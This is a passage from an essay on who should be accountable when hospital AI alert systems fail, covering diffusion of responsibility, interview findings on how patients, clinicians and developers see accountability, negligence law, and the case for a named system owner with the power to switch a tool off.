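The table gives operators some protection. A nurse who reported two bad alerts has done her part, and the hospital's records should show it. If she silenced every alarm without looking, she is to blame, though a manager who knew and did nothing shares the blame.

### When everyone is responsible

Spreading responsibility across four roles and a board carries the opposite risk, that each person assumes someone else is handling the problem. Suppose an evaluator who knows she alone is responsible has a 70% chance of reporting a warning sign. If four people share the job and each expects the others to do it, each might have only a 20% chance. The chance that at least one of them reports it is then 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, which is lower than the single evaluator's 70%.

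The interviews by Benda and colleagues suggest that hospitals could easily end up with nobody accountable when a model causes harm. Patients looked to their doctors and institutions for accountability, health professionals wanted clearly defined roles, and developers emphasised shared responsibility. The developers and professionals mostly thought that no one person or body could be held responsible. That may be true of everything that goes wrong with a model, but if they all say this to an injured patient, the patient has nobody to hold to account.

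The law of negligence reduces this problem for patients. The hospital can be liable for its employees' carelessness and for its own poor organisation, so a patient need not always identify which employee should have spoken up. One person's fault also does not excuse another's. The buyer who hid the list of inputs and the manager who ignored three wards can both be fully to blame, even if a court later divides the damages between them.

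But compensation does not ensure that somebody acts before the next patient is harmed. That requires one person for each fact in the table whose job is to pass it on, and one person for each system who decides whether to keep using it. A developer in Benda and colleagues' study asked for "some responsible party who's well informed" to make such decisions and keep track of how well the tools were working.

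A named owner needs the results of local tests, time to read them, and the power to switch the alarm off without asking the executive who bought it. If she has only a title, a sceptic could rightly say that she is just a more senior person for the board to blame and dismiss after an accident. If the board withheld any of the three, it can hardly blame her for the whole failure.
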